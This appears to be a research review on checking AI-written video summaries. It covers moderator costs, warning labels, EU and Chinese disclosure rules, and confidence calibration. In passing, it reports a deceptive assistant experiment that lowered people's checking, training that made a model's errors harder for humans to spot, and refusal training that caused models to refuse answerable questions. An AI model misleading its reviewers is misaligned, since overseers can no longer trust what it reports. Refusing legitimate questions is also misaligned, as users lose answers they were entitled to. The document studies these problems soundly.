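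This gives hosts much more control than Catherine had over YouTube's chat summaries. There is no evidence yet on how carefully hosts read the intros. A platform could find out by recording how often hosts edit or reject them, and by checking a random sample of the intros they share.

Paid moderators have no personal stake in the video, but they know less about it. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), professionals labelled 1,500 social media videos for risks to advertisers, such as drugs or military conflict. They reviewed at most the first minute of each video, and the work cost $974, or about 65 cents per video. Their F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for six models that cost between $25 and $459.

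The comparison favours the human reviewers somewhat, because their score came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of their labels. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. Still, the examples show how models and people can complement each other. All six models wrongly put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. But they correctly put a video about a fictional serial killer in the category for death and injury, a label the human reviewer had missed.

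Moderators with special training can check much finer detail. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience in film, games or design to correct descriptions of about 400 words for clips of about six seconds. A model wrote a draft, the expert listed its mistakes, and the model revised the text. The model wrote in one draft that a man held a knife in one hand and a water balloon in the other. The expert noted that he held the knife in both hands and popped a balloon that somebody else had thrown.

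The project's own annotators rated the drafts 3.9 out of 5 for quality, the corrected versions 5.0, and descriptions by untrained crowdworkers 3.2. The 5.0 therefore means only that the annotators found nothing left to fix. Each clip took about 15 minutes, and annotators earned a base rate of $30 for ten clips. New annotators needed six weeks to three months of paid training. Platforms could not do this for ordinary posts, but they could use such experts to build a small, reliable test set.

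Platforms don't have to pay viewers to report errors. A video can have many viewers, and some know the subject better than any moderator. But they see the summary only after it is published, and many won't have watched the part of the video that contradicts it. A video with 50 views may never get a report, and viewers probably report dull mistakes less often than absurd ones.

Viewers can also try to hide the text, but that doesn't correct it for anyone else. PiunikaWeb reported that during TikTok's test of AI overviews, one user suggested turning off a setting called "display object tags", but another said it didn't work.

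### The hours needed for a million videos

Suppose a platform wants to check summaries of a million one-minute videos. The table assumes that a moderator takes 90 seconds to watch a video and compare it with its summary, and that checking ten claims one by one takes three minutes in total. The two-stage check uses the share of videos that the model flagged in *MELON*.

| Who checks | Time per video checked | Hours in total |
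|---|---|---|
| Posters, who only read the summary | 15 seconds | 4,200 |
| Moderators, for flagged videos only (17%) | 90 seconds | 4,300 |
| Moderators, for every video | 90 seconds | 25,000 |
| Moderators, for every claim | 3 minutes | 50,000 |
| Experts, at the pace in Cen and colleagues' project | 15 minutes | 250,000 |

25,000 hours of work is more than 3,000 eight-hour days. Checking every video once would cost about $650,000 at 65 cents per video, while checking only the flagged videos would cost about $111,000. A first pass by a cheap model would add roughly $19,000 at the prices Levi and colleagues paid.

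The real costs could be higher, because checking a whole summary takes a moderator longer than answering a yes-or-no question about drugs. The two-stage check also misses any errors the model fails to flag. If the model's recall is 85% and one summary in six is faulty, as in *MELON*, about 25,000 faulty summaries would get through. A platform could reduce the cost further by having people check only videos that reach a certain number of views, or only subjects such as health, where an error can do serious harm.

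Asking posters to check the summaries of their own videos would take about as many hours in total as having moderators check the flagged videos, but the work would be spread over a million people and cover every summary. The main uncertainty is whether posters would spend 15 seconds reading or just tap "approve".

### Why reviewers miss errors

An omission, such as the missing car crash in the first section, gives a reviewer no statement to check. The reviewer has to know what happened before reading the summary, so it helps to watch the video first and write down its main events. A second model could also list the main events without being given the summary, and software would then compare its list with the summary.

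Fluent text can also make people less careful. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations from language models helped people verify claims faster, but misled them when the explanations were wrong. A reviewer who has just approved 30 correct summaries has little reason to expect an error in the next one. In the experiment with a deceptive assistant, people checked less after two rounds of mostly correct answers. Reviewers who work from memory may adopt the summary's version of events, as some people did with the road sign.

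Platforms can test reviewers by adding a few summaries with known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They can also pay reviewers for finding mistakes. In the project by Cen and colleagues, a second reviewer earned $15 for checking a set of ten videos with few or no errors, and up to $35 if the first annotator had made many.

Some errors are hard for even a careful reviewer to see. When a person facing the camera moves to their left, they move towards the right of the picture, and both trained annotators and models confuse the two.

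### Errors that people struggle to see

Pang and colleagues measured how hard it is to spot errors in statements about photos, not videos. For each item, five volunteers had 20 seconds to decide whether a statement matched a photo. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four volunteers judged it correctly, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did but typically needed more than 12 seconds. The dataset has 2,728 cases: 1,114 obvious errors, 715 elusive ones and 899 cases without an error.

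People can catch one error about a photo and miss another. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of people rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

The researchers then trained models on these cases with DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning similar to the GRPO method in the previous section. They compared it with their own version, DAPO-V, which penalises a wrong answer more if people find the error hard to spot. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns

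−*k* × (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of people who judged the case correctly. With *k* = 1, a wrong answer about the wooden boat earns −0.8, and one about the cloudless sky earns −0.2. During training, software raises *k* when the model makes too many errors that people would miss, and lowers it when the model makes few.

The table shows results for one open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. For the last two columns, ten people judged sentences from the models' photo descriptions, including 100 false ones from each version.

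| Version | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on elusive errors | False sentences that people caught | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.7% | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| DAPO | 77.3% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| DAPO-V | 79.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate, but people caught fewer of its remaining errors. DAPO-V improved both accuracy and people's detection of errors. The evidence comes from only ten people. The prompt also told the models to make "bold inferences" about unclear details, which produces more guesses than a normal prompt would.

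Reviewers on a platform would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did. The participants had good reason to be suspicious because they saw only about ten true sentences for every 100 false ones, whereas a platform's reviewers would mostly see true claims. The test also excluded any errors the researchers missed, since they had to find the false sentences themselves beforehand. Nobody has repeated the experiment with video, where a reviewer also has to catch the right moment.

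The number of errors that reach readers depends on how many the model makes as well as the share that people catch. People missed 30% of the original model's errors and 40% of the DAPO version's, so DAPO has to cut the number of errors by at least a quarter to avoid letting more through. It cut them by 42% on the study's own questions, which is enough. But on a separate test of photo captions, the rate of naming absent objects fell only from 29.6% to 28.8%. If the same is true of summaries, a platform could train a slightly more accurate model and still publish more errors after human review. DAPO-V avoided this problem in the study, because people missed only 23% of its errors.

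## Do visible AI warnings protect viewers?

Visible AI warnings probably help viewers a little, but people still miss most subtle errors. In a 2024 experiment with written answers, people recognised 32% of subtly false answers with a warning and 25% without one. The warning did not noticeably lower their trust in correct answers. Neither that experiment nor two later ones on where to place AI summaries used video. European and Chinese law require a notice on some AI-written text, but a platform can comply even if the summary is false.

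### Three messages in one notice

A notice on a summary can state that AI wrote the text, that the text may be wrong, or that a particular sentence is doubtful.

A notice that text is AI-generated mainly shows viewers who is responsible for it. Without the words "AI overview" on TikTok's descriptions, some viewers might have thought that Charli D'Amelio had described her own video as a collection of blueberries. Such a notice therefore protects posters too. It is less useful for judging whether a claim is true, and it made no detectable difference in the road-sign experiment.

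A warning that the text may be wrong gives viewers a reason to check it but doesn't show which claims are doubtful. If a summary contains ten claims, they have to check all ten. Marking the doubtful sentence would save most of that work, if the system could identify it.

### Will viewers see the warning?

A warning protects only those viewers who see it, believe it, become more careful and can then tell true claims from false ones.

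Whether viewers see a warning depends largely on the platform. YouTube's help page for Ask YouTube says that "Quality and accuracy may vary" and that the tool may produce inaccurate or offensive information, including about people. It also tells viewers not to rely on the answers as medical, legal or financial advice. The March 2026 version of the page included the statement about quality and the warning against relying on the answers, but didn't mention inaccurate or offensive information.

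The newer wording is more candid, but it is on a help page, which few people will open before asking about a cooking clip. "Accuracy may vary" is also vague, since it could mean that an answer is slightly imprecise or that the event it describes never happened.

YouTube gives much more prominence to its notice for realistic videos made or altered with AI. In 2026, it moved that notice directly below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts, so that viewers would get the context "at a glance". The same reasoning would support putting a warning about a summary beside the summary.

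The name of TikTok's overviews identified them as AI-generated, but McMahon and PiunikaWeb describe no accompanying notice about errors. TikTok's terms of service disclaim liability for generative AI features, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in July. Hardly anyone reads terms of service before expanding a caption, so a disclaimer there does not protect viewers, though it can protect the company.

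### A warning on 18 answers

The best direct test of a warning about errors is *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, January 2024). In the study, 419 American adults saw 18 general-knowledge questions with answers by GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each person saw six correct answers, six with subtle fabrications and six with obvious ones. For instance, the colour white in one correct answer became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and neon green in the obvious one.

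About half of the participants saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer. All participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Rating a false answer 1 or 2 counted as recognising it as false.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, warning |
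|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more sceptical of false answers but not of correct ones, which is ideal. However, the effect was small. Even with a warning on every answer, people missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications and more than two-fifths of the obvious ones.

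The recognition rates may slightly understate how well participants did. Rating a mostly correct answer with one false detail as "somewhat accurate" was reasonable, but the researchers counted it as a miss. This affects both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The warning also changed participants' behaviour less than their opinions. Before rating each answer, they could like, dislike or share it. Those who saw the warning disliked 31% of the answers, compared with 27% for those who didn't, but the warning had no significant effect on likes or shares. A viewer who partly doubts a funny video summary might well still share it.

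Nahar and colleagues asked about accuracy 18 times, which probably made both groups more careful than people are when they scroll through videos. The experiment can't show whether a warning would matter more to people who aren't already thinking about accuracy, or whether they would skip it.

### What a careful viewer can check

Participants in that experiment could use their general knowledge. When asked why they had judged answers to be false, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense.

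These clues are less useful for a video summary. "The man cracks three eggs" is logical and sensible even if he cracked two, so even a careful reader has to watch the clip to catch the error. A warning on a video summary could therefore work worse than the one in the experiment for people who read only the summary, but better for people who also watch the video, because they can check the summary against it.

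So it matters a great deal whether a warning makes people play the video. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, people rarely checked the deceptive assistant's answers about longer videos. That assistant never hedged, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would have led people to check more often. But a five-minute video takes just as long to check with a warning as without one.

A link from each claim to the relevant moment in the video would make the claim easier for doubtful viewers to check. The link could go in the same place as the warning.

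### Readers who already distrust AI

Warnings assume that readers trust AI too much, which wasn't the problem in the experiment behind *First Impressions* (September 2026).

The researchers asked 278 American adults to judge four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading four actual reviews. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers took the summaries from Amazon and edited them by hand to make positive and negative versions, for example by changing the camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow".

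On average, people's attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the AI summary on a five-point scale. The regression estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had roughly the same influence whether they came first or second, and when the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

When participants then ranked the sources by helpfulness, they put the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases.

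The researchers conclude that warnings meant to raise scepticism may not work here because people are already sceptical, and that people would instead need to realise that a text they discount has influenced them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare summaries with and without a warning. The evidence that people were influenced without realising it is also weaker than it looks, because participants ranked helpfulness rather than influence. Someone could admit that a summary changed their mind and still find the reviews more helpful. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

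Nahar and colleagues' results are also a reason not to give up on warnings altogether, because their participants did become more sceptical of false answers. The two experiments set different tasks, and people can apply a warning more easily when asked "Is this accurate?" than when forming a general impression of a camera or a video.

### A summary at the top of the page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested placement on a larger scale. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

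The summaries added no facts to the results, yet they moved people's attitudes by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with a page without a summary. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, though only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

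The sample page carried the heading "AI Overview", so labeling the summary as AI-generated didn't eliminate its influence. The experiment can't show whether the heading reduced that influence, because it didn't test a summary without one. People trusted the summary about equally in both positions, even though it changed their attitudes more when it was at the top. Asking viewers how much they trust a summary is therefore a poor way to measure how much it affects them.

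Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who generally trusted AI, but summaries of harms affected attitudes about equally at every level of trust. A warning that lowers trust might therefore protect people from an AI summary that praises raw milk but do little against one that condemns it. This is a guess, since people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways.

These results suggest that a platform could limit a summary's influence by moving it down the page. On TikTok, the video usually starts playing before anyone expands the caption, so the viewer's first impression already comes from the video. An AI answer above YouTube's search results comes before any video, as in the experiment. But that answer is meant to help people choose what to watch, and it can't do that from the bottom of the page.

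### The same notice on every summary

People tend to stop noticing a message they see all the time, which psychologists call habituation. The experiments above were too short to measure it. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment typically finished in about 16 minutes, and two-thirds of the answers they read were false, so the warning must often have seemed justified.

On a platform, by contrast, at least half of the warnings would appear on summaries with nothing wrong in them. By the earlier estimate, between 11% and 46% of three-claim summaries contain an unsupported claim. Viewers wouldn't notice many of those errors, so they could reasonably conclude that the warning is a formality.

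A notice that appears on every summary also can't help anyone tell a good summary from a bad one. It can teach new users that AI makes mistakes, but people who already know this learn nothing from the notice.

The opposite risk is that people take the warning too seriously and doubt correct summaries. In research on news cited by Nahar and colleagues, Martel and Rand (2023) found that warning labels reduced belief in misinformation, while van der Meer and colleagues (2023) found that warnings also reduced trust in authentic news.

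Even a tiny loss of trust in true claims could outweigh a warning's benefit, because true claims are far more common than false ones. Suppose viewers read 1,000 claims, 50 of them subtly false. At the rates in the 2024 experiment, a warning would raise the number of false claims they recognise from about 13 to 16. If it also made them reject an extra 1% of the 950 true claims, they would wrongly reject nearly ten more. The gain and the loss would be equal if they rejected about an extra 0.3% of the true claims.

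The 2024 experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a loss of that size, since its results are compatible with a warning that lowers the average rating of correct answers by up to about 0.08 points. But doubting a correct claim often does little harm, because the viewer may just replay a few seconds of the video. Believing a wrong dose of medicine can be far more harmful. That is an argument for showing strong warnings on health videos and leaving them off summaries of dance clips, which would also slow viewers' habituation to the warnings.

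A platform could measure the warning's effects on real videos. It would show the warning to a random half of viewers, then compare how often viewers in each half replay the relevant moment and correctly answer a question about the video, in the first week and again three months later.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. It requires companies to be open about their use of AI, and three of its duties could affect text about videos.

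| Duty | In force | Does it reach AI text about videos? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they interact directly with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes for a chat assistant such as Ask YouTube, but probably not for a summary that simply appears under a post |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Probably, but the mark doesn't have to be visible to viewers |
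| Visibly disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Probably for a summary of war footage, but not for one of a cooking clip |

The later date in the second row comes from the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act. It gave systems already on the market four more months to add the marks, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. That extension ended on 2 December. Companies don't have to mark content already in circulation before August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

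The company that develops a system and offers it under its own name has the duty to mark output. The organisation that uses the system to publish text has the duty to disclose. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* notes that both duties can apply to a single system. Google develops Gemini and runs YouTube, so it probably has both duties there. A smaller platform that rents a model would have only the duty to disclose when it publishes the model's text.

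The phrase "matters of public interest" is the most open to dispute. The guidelines the European Commission (2026) adopted on 20 July have a separate part on it. A summary of a video about vaccines or a missile strike would very likely qualify if everyone who opens the post can read it. A chat answer that only one viewer can read may not count as published.

A publisher doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote a text if somebody holds editorial responsibility for it and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The guidelines set a high standard for this exception, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. The reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts, and the public must be able to identify whoever is responsible. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the review.

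Most of the checks in the previous section would not meet this requirement. Review by a second model doesn't count, because a human has to do the check. A poster's glance before tapping "approve" doesn't count either. A live-stream summary that AI keeps updating would lose the exception at the first substantial update.

A platform can either check a summary properly or disclose that AI wrote it. Checking a million summaries would take moderators thousands of working days, while labeling them "AI-generated" takes almost no work, so few platforms will choose to check.

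### Disclosure is not accuracy

According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, Article 50 requires transparency about AI but doesn't restrict what companies use it for. If a platform's summary doubles the dose that the pharmacist in the first section recommends, a clear AI notice meets the duty to disclose, but the viewer still has the wrong dose.

Other laws may still make the platform responsible for the error, and courts disagree about how much a notice helps the platform. In the Walters case, the Georgia court counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour. Courts in Beijing, Nanjing and Hangzhou have been stricter, according to Sina's *AI生成内容免责牌失灵* (2026), holding that a publisher can't escape its duty to check that content is true and lawful by labelling it "AI-generated". The article is self-published, which makes it a weak source for court rulings.

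Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated text, sound, pictures and video, as well as hidden labels in file metadata. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, such as Kuaishou and TikTok's sister app Douyin, but not to TikTok or YouTube, which don't operate there. A chatbot that answers questions about a video on Douyin would need a visible label, and an automatic summary very probably would too.

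For text, the Chinese rules allow the label at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. A platform could therefore comply by putting the label after the last sentence, where someone who reads only the first line of a summary would not see it.

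## Can a system show how sure it is?

A system can attach a confidence score to a video summary, but the score is often too high and covers only what the summary includes. In one test of Gemini 2.0 Flash, withholding the least confident answers cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, but left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Even an accurate score helps only if viewers use it well. In an experiment with AI search answers, people trusted answers with a false link about as much as answers with only valid links.

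### Three ways to get a confidence value

Software can read a model's confidence from its word probabilities, ask the model to state it, or check how well repeated answers agree.

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) used word probabilities to measure a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions about videos. The software takes the model's probabilities for the letters A to E, scales them to add up to 1, and uses the highest as the confidence value. This method is harder to apply to a summary, because many different sentences can have the same meaning. A model might split its probability between "The ball hits the post" and "The shot strikes the woodwork", which makes each look unlikely even if the model gives little probability to any other outcome.

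Developers also need access to a model's probabilities. *OmniHalluc-L* (2026) could not apply its confidence method to closed audio-video models because it lacked this access, although Ortiz obtained the probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's cloud service.

Any model can give a percentage for how sure it is, but it generates that number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number can be wrong too.

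To measure agreement, a developer has the model describe the same video several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Software then groups descriptions that mean the same thing, so that paraphrases don't count as disagreement. *HEDGE* (2025) does this for images. Generating ten descriptions takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one.

### Calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove correct. To measure it, researchers put claims with similar confidence into groups and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

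sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 claims.

| Average confidence | Claims | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 10 points | 6.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 10 points | 1.0 |

The calibration error is 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and both kinds of gap add to the error.

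A low calibration error doesn't make a signal useful. In the example, 75% of the claims are correct, so a system that gave every claim a confidence of 75% would have a calibration error of zero, but viewers still wouldn't know which claims to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this limit. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

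### How well calibrated are current models?

A model's stated confidence is usually too high. On the Vietnamese questions in *VMMU* (2025), which combine text and pictures, GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged 97%, with a calibration error of 48 points. The reasoning model o3 averaged 57%, with an error of 18 points. Newer models can be just as overconfident about unfamiliar subjects. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of culturally specific text questions, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%.

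*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that language models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If this holds for video, a confidence value will be least reliable for fast, confusing clips, where viewers need it most. Switching to a more accurate model may not help. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

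The probabilities a model assigns to its words range from useful to worthless as a measure of how sure it is. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 99.9% and got 55.6% right. Every answer fell in the top confidence group, so a platform that accepted only answers with confidence above 90% would have accepted all of them.

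In *CADER* (2026), by contrast, accuracy on five long-video tests rose steadily with the gap between the model's probabilities for its two most likely answers. On one test, LongVideoBench, the model was right 66% of the time when the gap was 0.90 to 0.97, and 44% of the time when it was smaller. A gap of 0.90 requires the top answer to have a probability of at least 90%, so the probabilities were far too high, although they ranked the answers well.

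Agreement among a model's answers can be a better-calibrated measure of certainty than the confidence it states. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared a model's answers to the same question when it was given the same table in different formats. This cut the calibration error by 45% to 63% in five models. The method is harder to apply to video because changing the frames can remove the evidence, whereas reformatting a table loses no information.

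### Ten descriptions of one shot

In the football clip from the section on causes, a striker shoots, the ball bounces off the post, and he drops to his knees. Suppose a model describes the clip ten times. In seven descriptions he scores, in two he hits the post, and in one the goalkeeper saves the shot.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the descriptions spread across different meanings. If *p* is the share of descriptions with a given meaning, the entropy is the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over all the meanings:

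−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. For ten descriptions, entropy ranges from 0 nats if they all have the same meaning to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if each has a different meaning.

The entropy of 0.80 is a reason to doubt the goal, which is useful because the most common description is wrong. But if the striker scored in all ten descriptions, the entropy would be zero and the summary would still be false. Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but a model with a strong prior can make the same mistake every time.

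Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoHEDGE*, found evidence of this problem in 1,460 questions about football clips lasting three to six seconds. They used a version of semantic entropy that also accounts for each answer's probability. When the models had to name the main event, this measure's AUROC was 0.46 to 0.50 for Qwen2-VL, no better than chance, and about 0.62 for the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

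A second measure also has the model answer from copies of the clip with altered brightness, colour and noise. It then uses both the spread of the answers and how much that spread changes when the picture gets worse. This usually worked better, but its highest AUROC was 0.67, meaning it scored a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one only about two times in three. It also needed up to about 20 answers per question. All three models in the test were small, and current models may do better.

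### When the system declines to answer

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence value is too low, which is called abstention. Ortiz tested this on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos by withholding every answer whose stated confidence fell below a minimum.

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
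| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The calibration error was 0.067 for all answers and 0.018 for those above the 0.71 threshold. That threshold withheld 105 answers, of which about 52 were wrong and 53 right, so users would have lost about one right answer for every wrong one they avoided.

Ortiz then gave the model six frames per video instead of 15 to 18. Average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and Ortiz concludes that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and the error rate rose by only about four percentage points. Among answers above the 0.71 confidence threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9%. In the paper's example, the removed frames showed how one dog held another down. The model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, so the threshold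 would have withheld it.

The stronger evidence comes from a test in which the model got frames from only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but confidence based on word probabilities fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

Training may help a system show how sure it is. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained text models to change their confidence as they received more or less evidence for a medical diagnosis or a question that required several facts. The confidence values then matched the models' success rates much better. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that calibration training can reduce calibration error in models that process images while their stated confidence still has little connection to what they wrote about the picture.

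### Answers, guesses and refusals

A video often gives clues to an answer without showing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, wrote 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activities. The clips show the answers to some questions, give only clues to others, and give neither for the rest. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring. The finished part supports a guess about what the worker will do next, which the clip doesn't show.

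The researchers first asked for a brief answer, as a user might, and then offered a choice between a direct answer, a hedged guess and a refusal.

| Model and prompt | Refused when there was no evidence | Made a correct, hedged guess when there were only clues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, brief answer | 47.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, three choices | 78.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, brief answer | 39.4% | 2.1% |
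| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three choices | 86.2% | 24.3% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer that the clues supported 85.5% of the time, but almost always stated it as fact. So the model could use the clues, and its main failure was not showing that it was guessing. Offering three choices is an easy improvement, and both models still refused fewer than 1% of the questions that the video answered. However, Gemini refused 35% of the questions with clues, when a guess would have been more useful.

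Training has to include hedged guesses as well as refusals. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse every question without a visible answer, it refused 92% of the questions that had clues to the answer. Training it to guess from those clues instead raised correct hedged guesses from 1.6% to 40.4%.

*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) showed that training models to refuse unanswerable questions can easily make them refuse answerable ones too. Without this training, one model correctly answered that there was no cat in a video, but named a breed when asked what breed the cat was. The training made such errors less common in three older models, but it also made them refuse 8% to 50% of the answerable questions they had previously got right.

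A model that picks a label from a fixed list has a similar problem when no label fits. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions about videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "none of the above" 33.9% of the time when that was an option, but rejected all the options only 2.4% of the time when it wasn't.

The models' confidence stayed close to its usual level, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of these errors. Giving the models more frames made them more accurate on the original questions but worse at detecting that the right option was missing. A labelling system should therefore include "none of these" in its list, but it can't rely on the model to choose it.

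### One number for a whole summary

A single confidence value for a whole summary can hide one weak claim. Suppose nine claims each have a 98% chance of being right and the tenth has a 40% chance. The average is 92%, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is only 0.98⁹ × 0.4, or 33%. A platform that wants a single number should show the chance that every claim is right, or the confidence of the weakest claim. Separate values for each claim would be more useful, because the viewer would know which claims to check.

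Even perfect confidence values for each claim don't show what a summary leaves out. Comparing summaries for agreement can make an omission look normal, as it would have for the animated road accident in the first section, where nearly all the AI summaries left out the collision. A model could check separately for missing events, but that judgment would need its own confidence value.

### Links and highlights in search answers

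In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several displays on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. They rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

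Some people got answers with links to sources, and in some of those answers the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Other people got answers with coloured highlights, where green meant Google had found similar content online and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers chose the colours by hand, so the experiment tested the display and not a model's actual confidence.

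| Comparison | Difference in trust |
|---|---|
| Links, compared with no links | +0.09 |
| One false link, compared with only valid links | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highlights, compared with no highlights | −0.16 |
| Only orange highlights, compared with orange and green | −0.34 |

Links raised trust slightly, and people didn't measurably penalise answers with one false link. Links added only about a third of a click per answer, so people probably left most of them unopened. A link can therefore make an unchecked answer look checked.

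Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but their figures don't clearly support this. No version had only green (high-confidence) highlights. If people saw the two highlighted versions about equally often, nearly all of the 0.16-point drop in trust came from the answers with only orange (low-confidence) highlights. People seem to have reacted sensibly to a display that showed only reasons for doubt.

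The experiment measured trust in the whole answer, so it can't show whether people doubted the right sentences. Lower trust is an improvement only if the answer is wrong. People with highlights spent about five seconds less on each answer than those without, while people with links spent about six seconds more.

Percentages may work better in some settings. *First Impressions* cites an experiment, unrelated to video, in which showing people a model's confidence helped them match their trust to the model's reliability. But it also cites research on online discussions, where showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made people conform to the majority view. Viewers might similarly treat "7 out of 10 descriptions agree" as a majority view, even though one model generated all ten.

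### What each display would tell a viewer

The false summary of the football clip reads, "The striker scores and falls to his knees in celebration." Suppose the system is 99% confident that he shoots, 70% that he scores, 98% that he falls to his knees and 68% that he is celebrating. The average is 84%.

| Display | What the viewer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage | "84% sure" | Doesn't show that the goal is in doubt |
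| Hedged phrase | "The striker appears to score" | "Appears" could mean 55% or 95% |
| Highlighted words | "scores" and "in celebration" in orange | The viewer still has to find the shot |
| Link to the moment | A button that plays the shot | Works only if the viewer presses it |
| No summary below 80% | The full false summary, because 84% passes | Uses the average, which hides the weak claims |
| No claim below 80% | "The striker shoots and falls to his knees" | Leaves out the result of the shot |

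The last display removes both errors but leaves something out. A better version would add, "It is unclear whether he scores." That sentence is short, shows exactly what is in doubt and gives the viewer a reason to watch.

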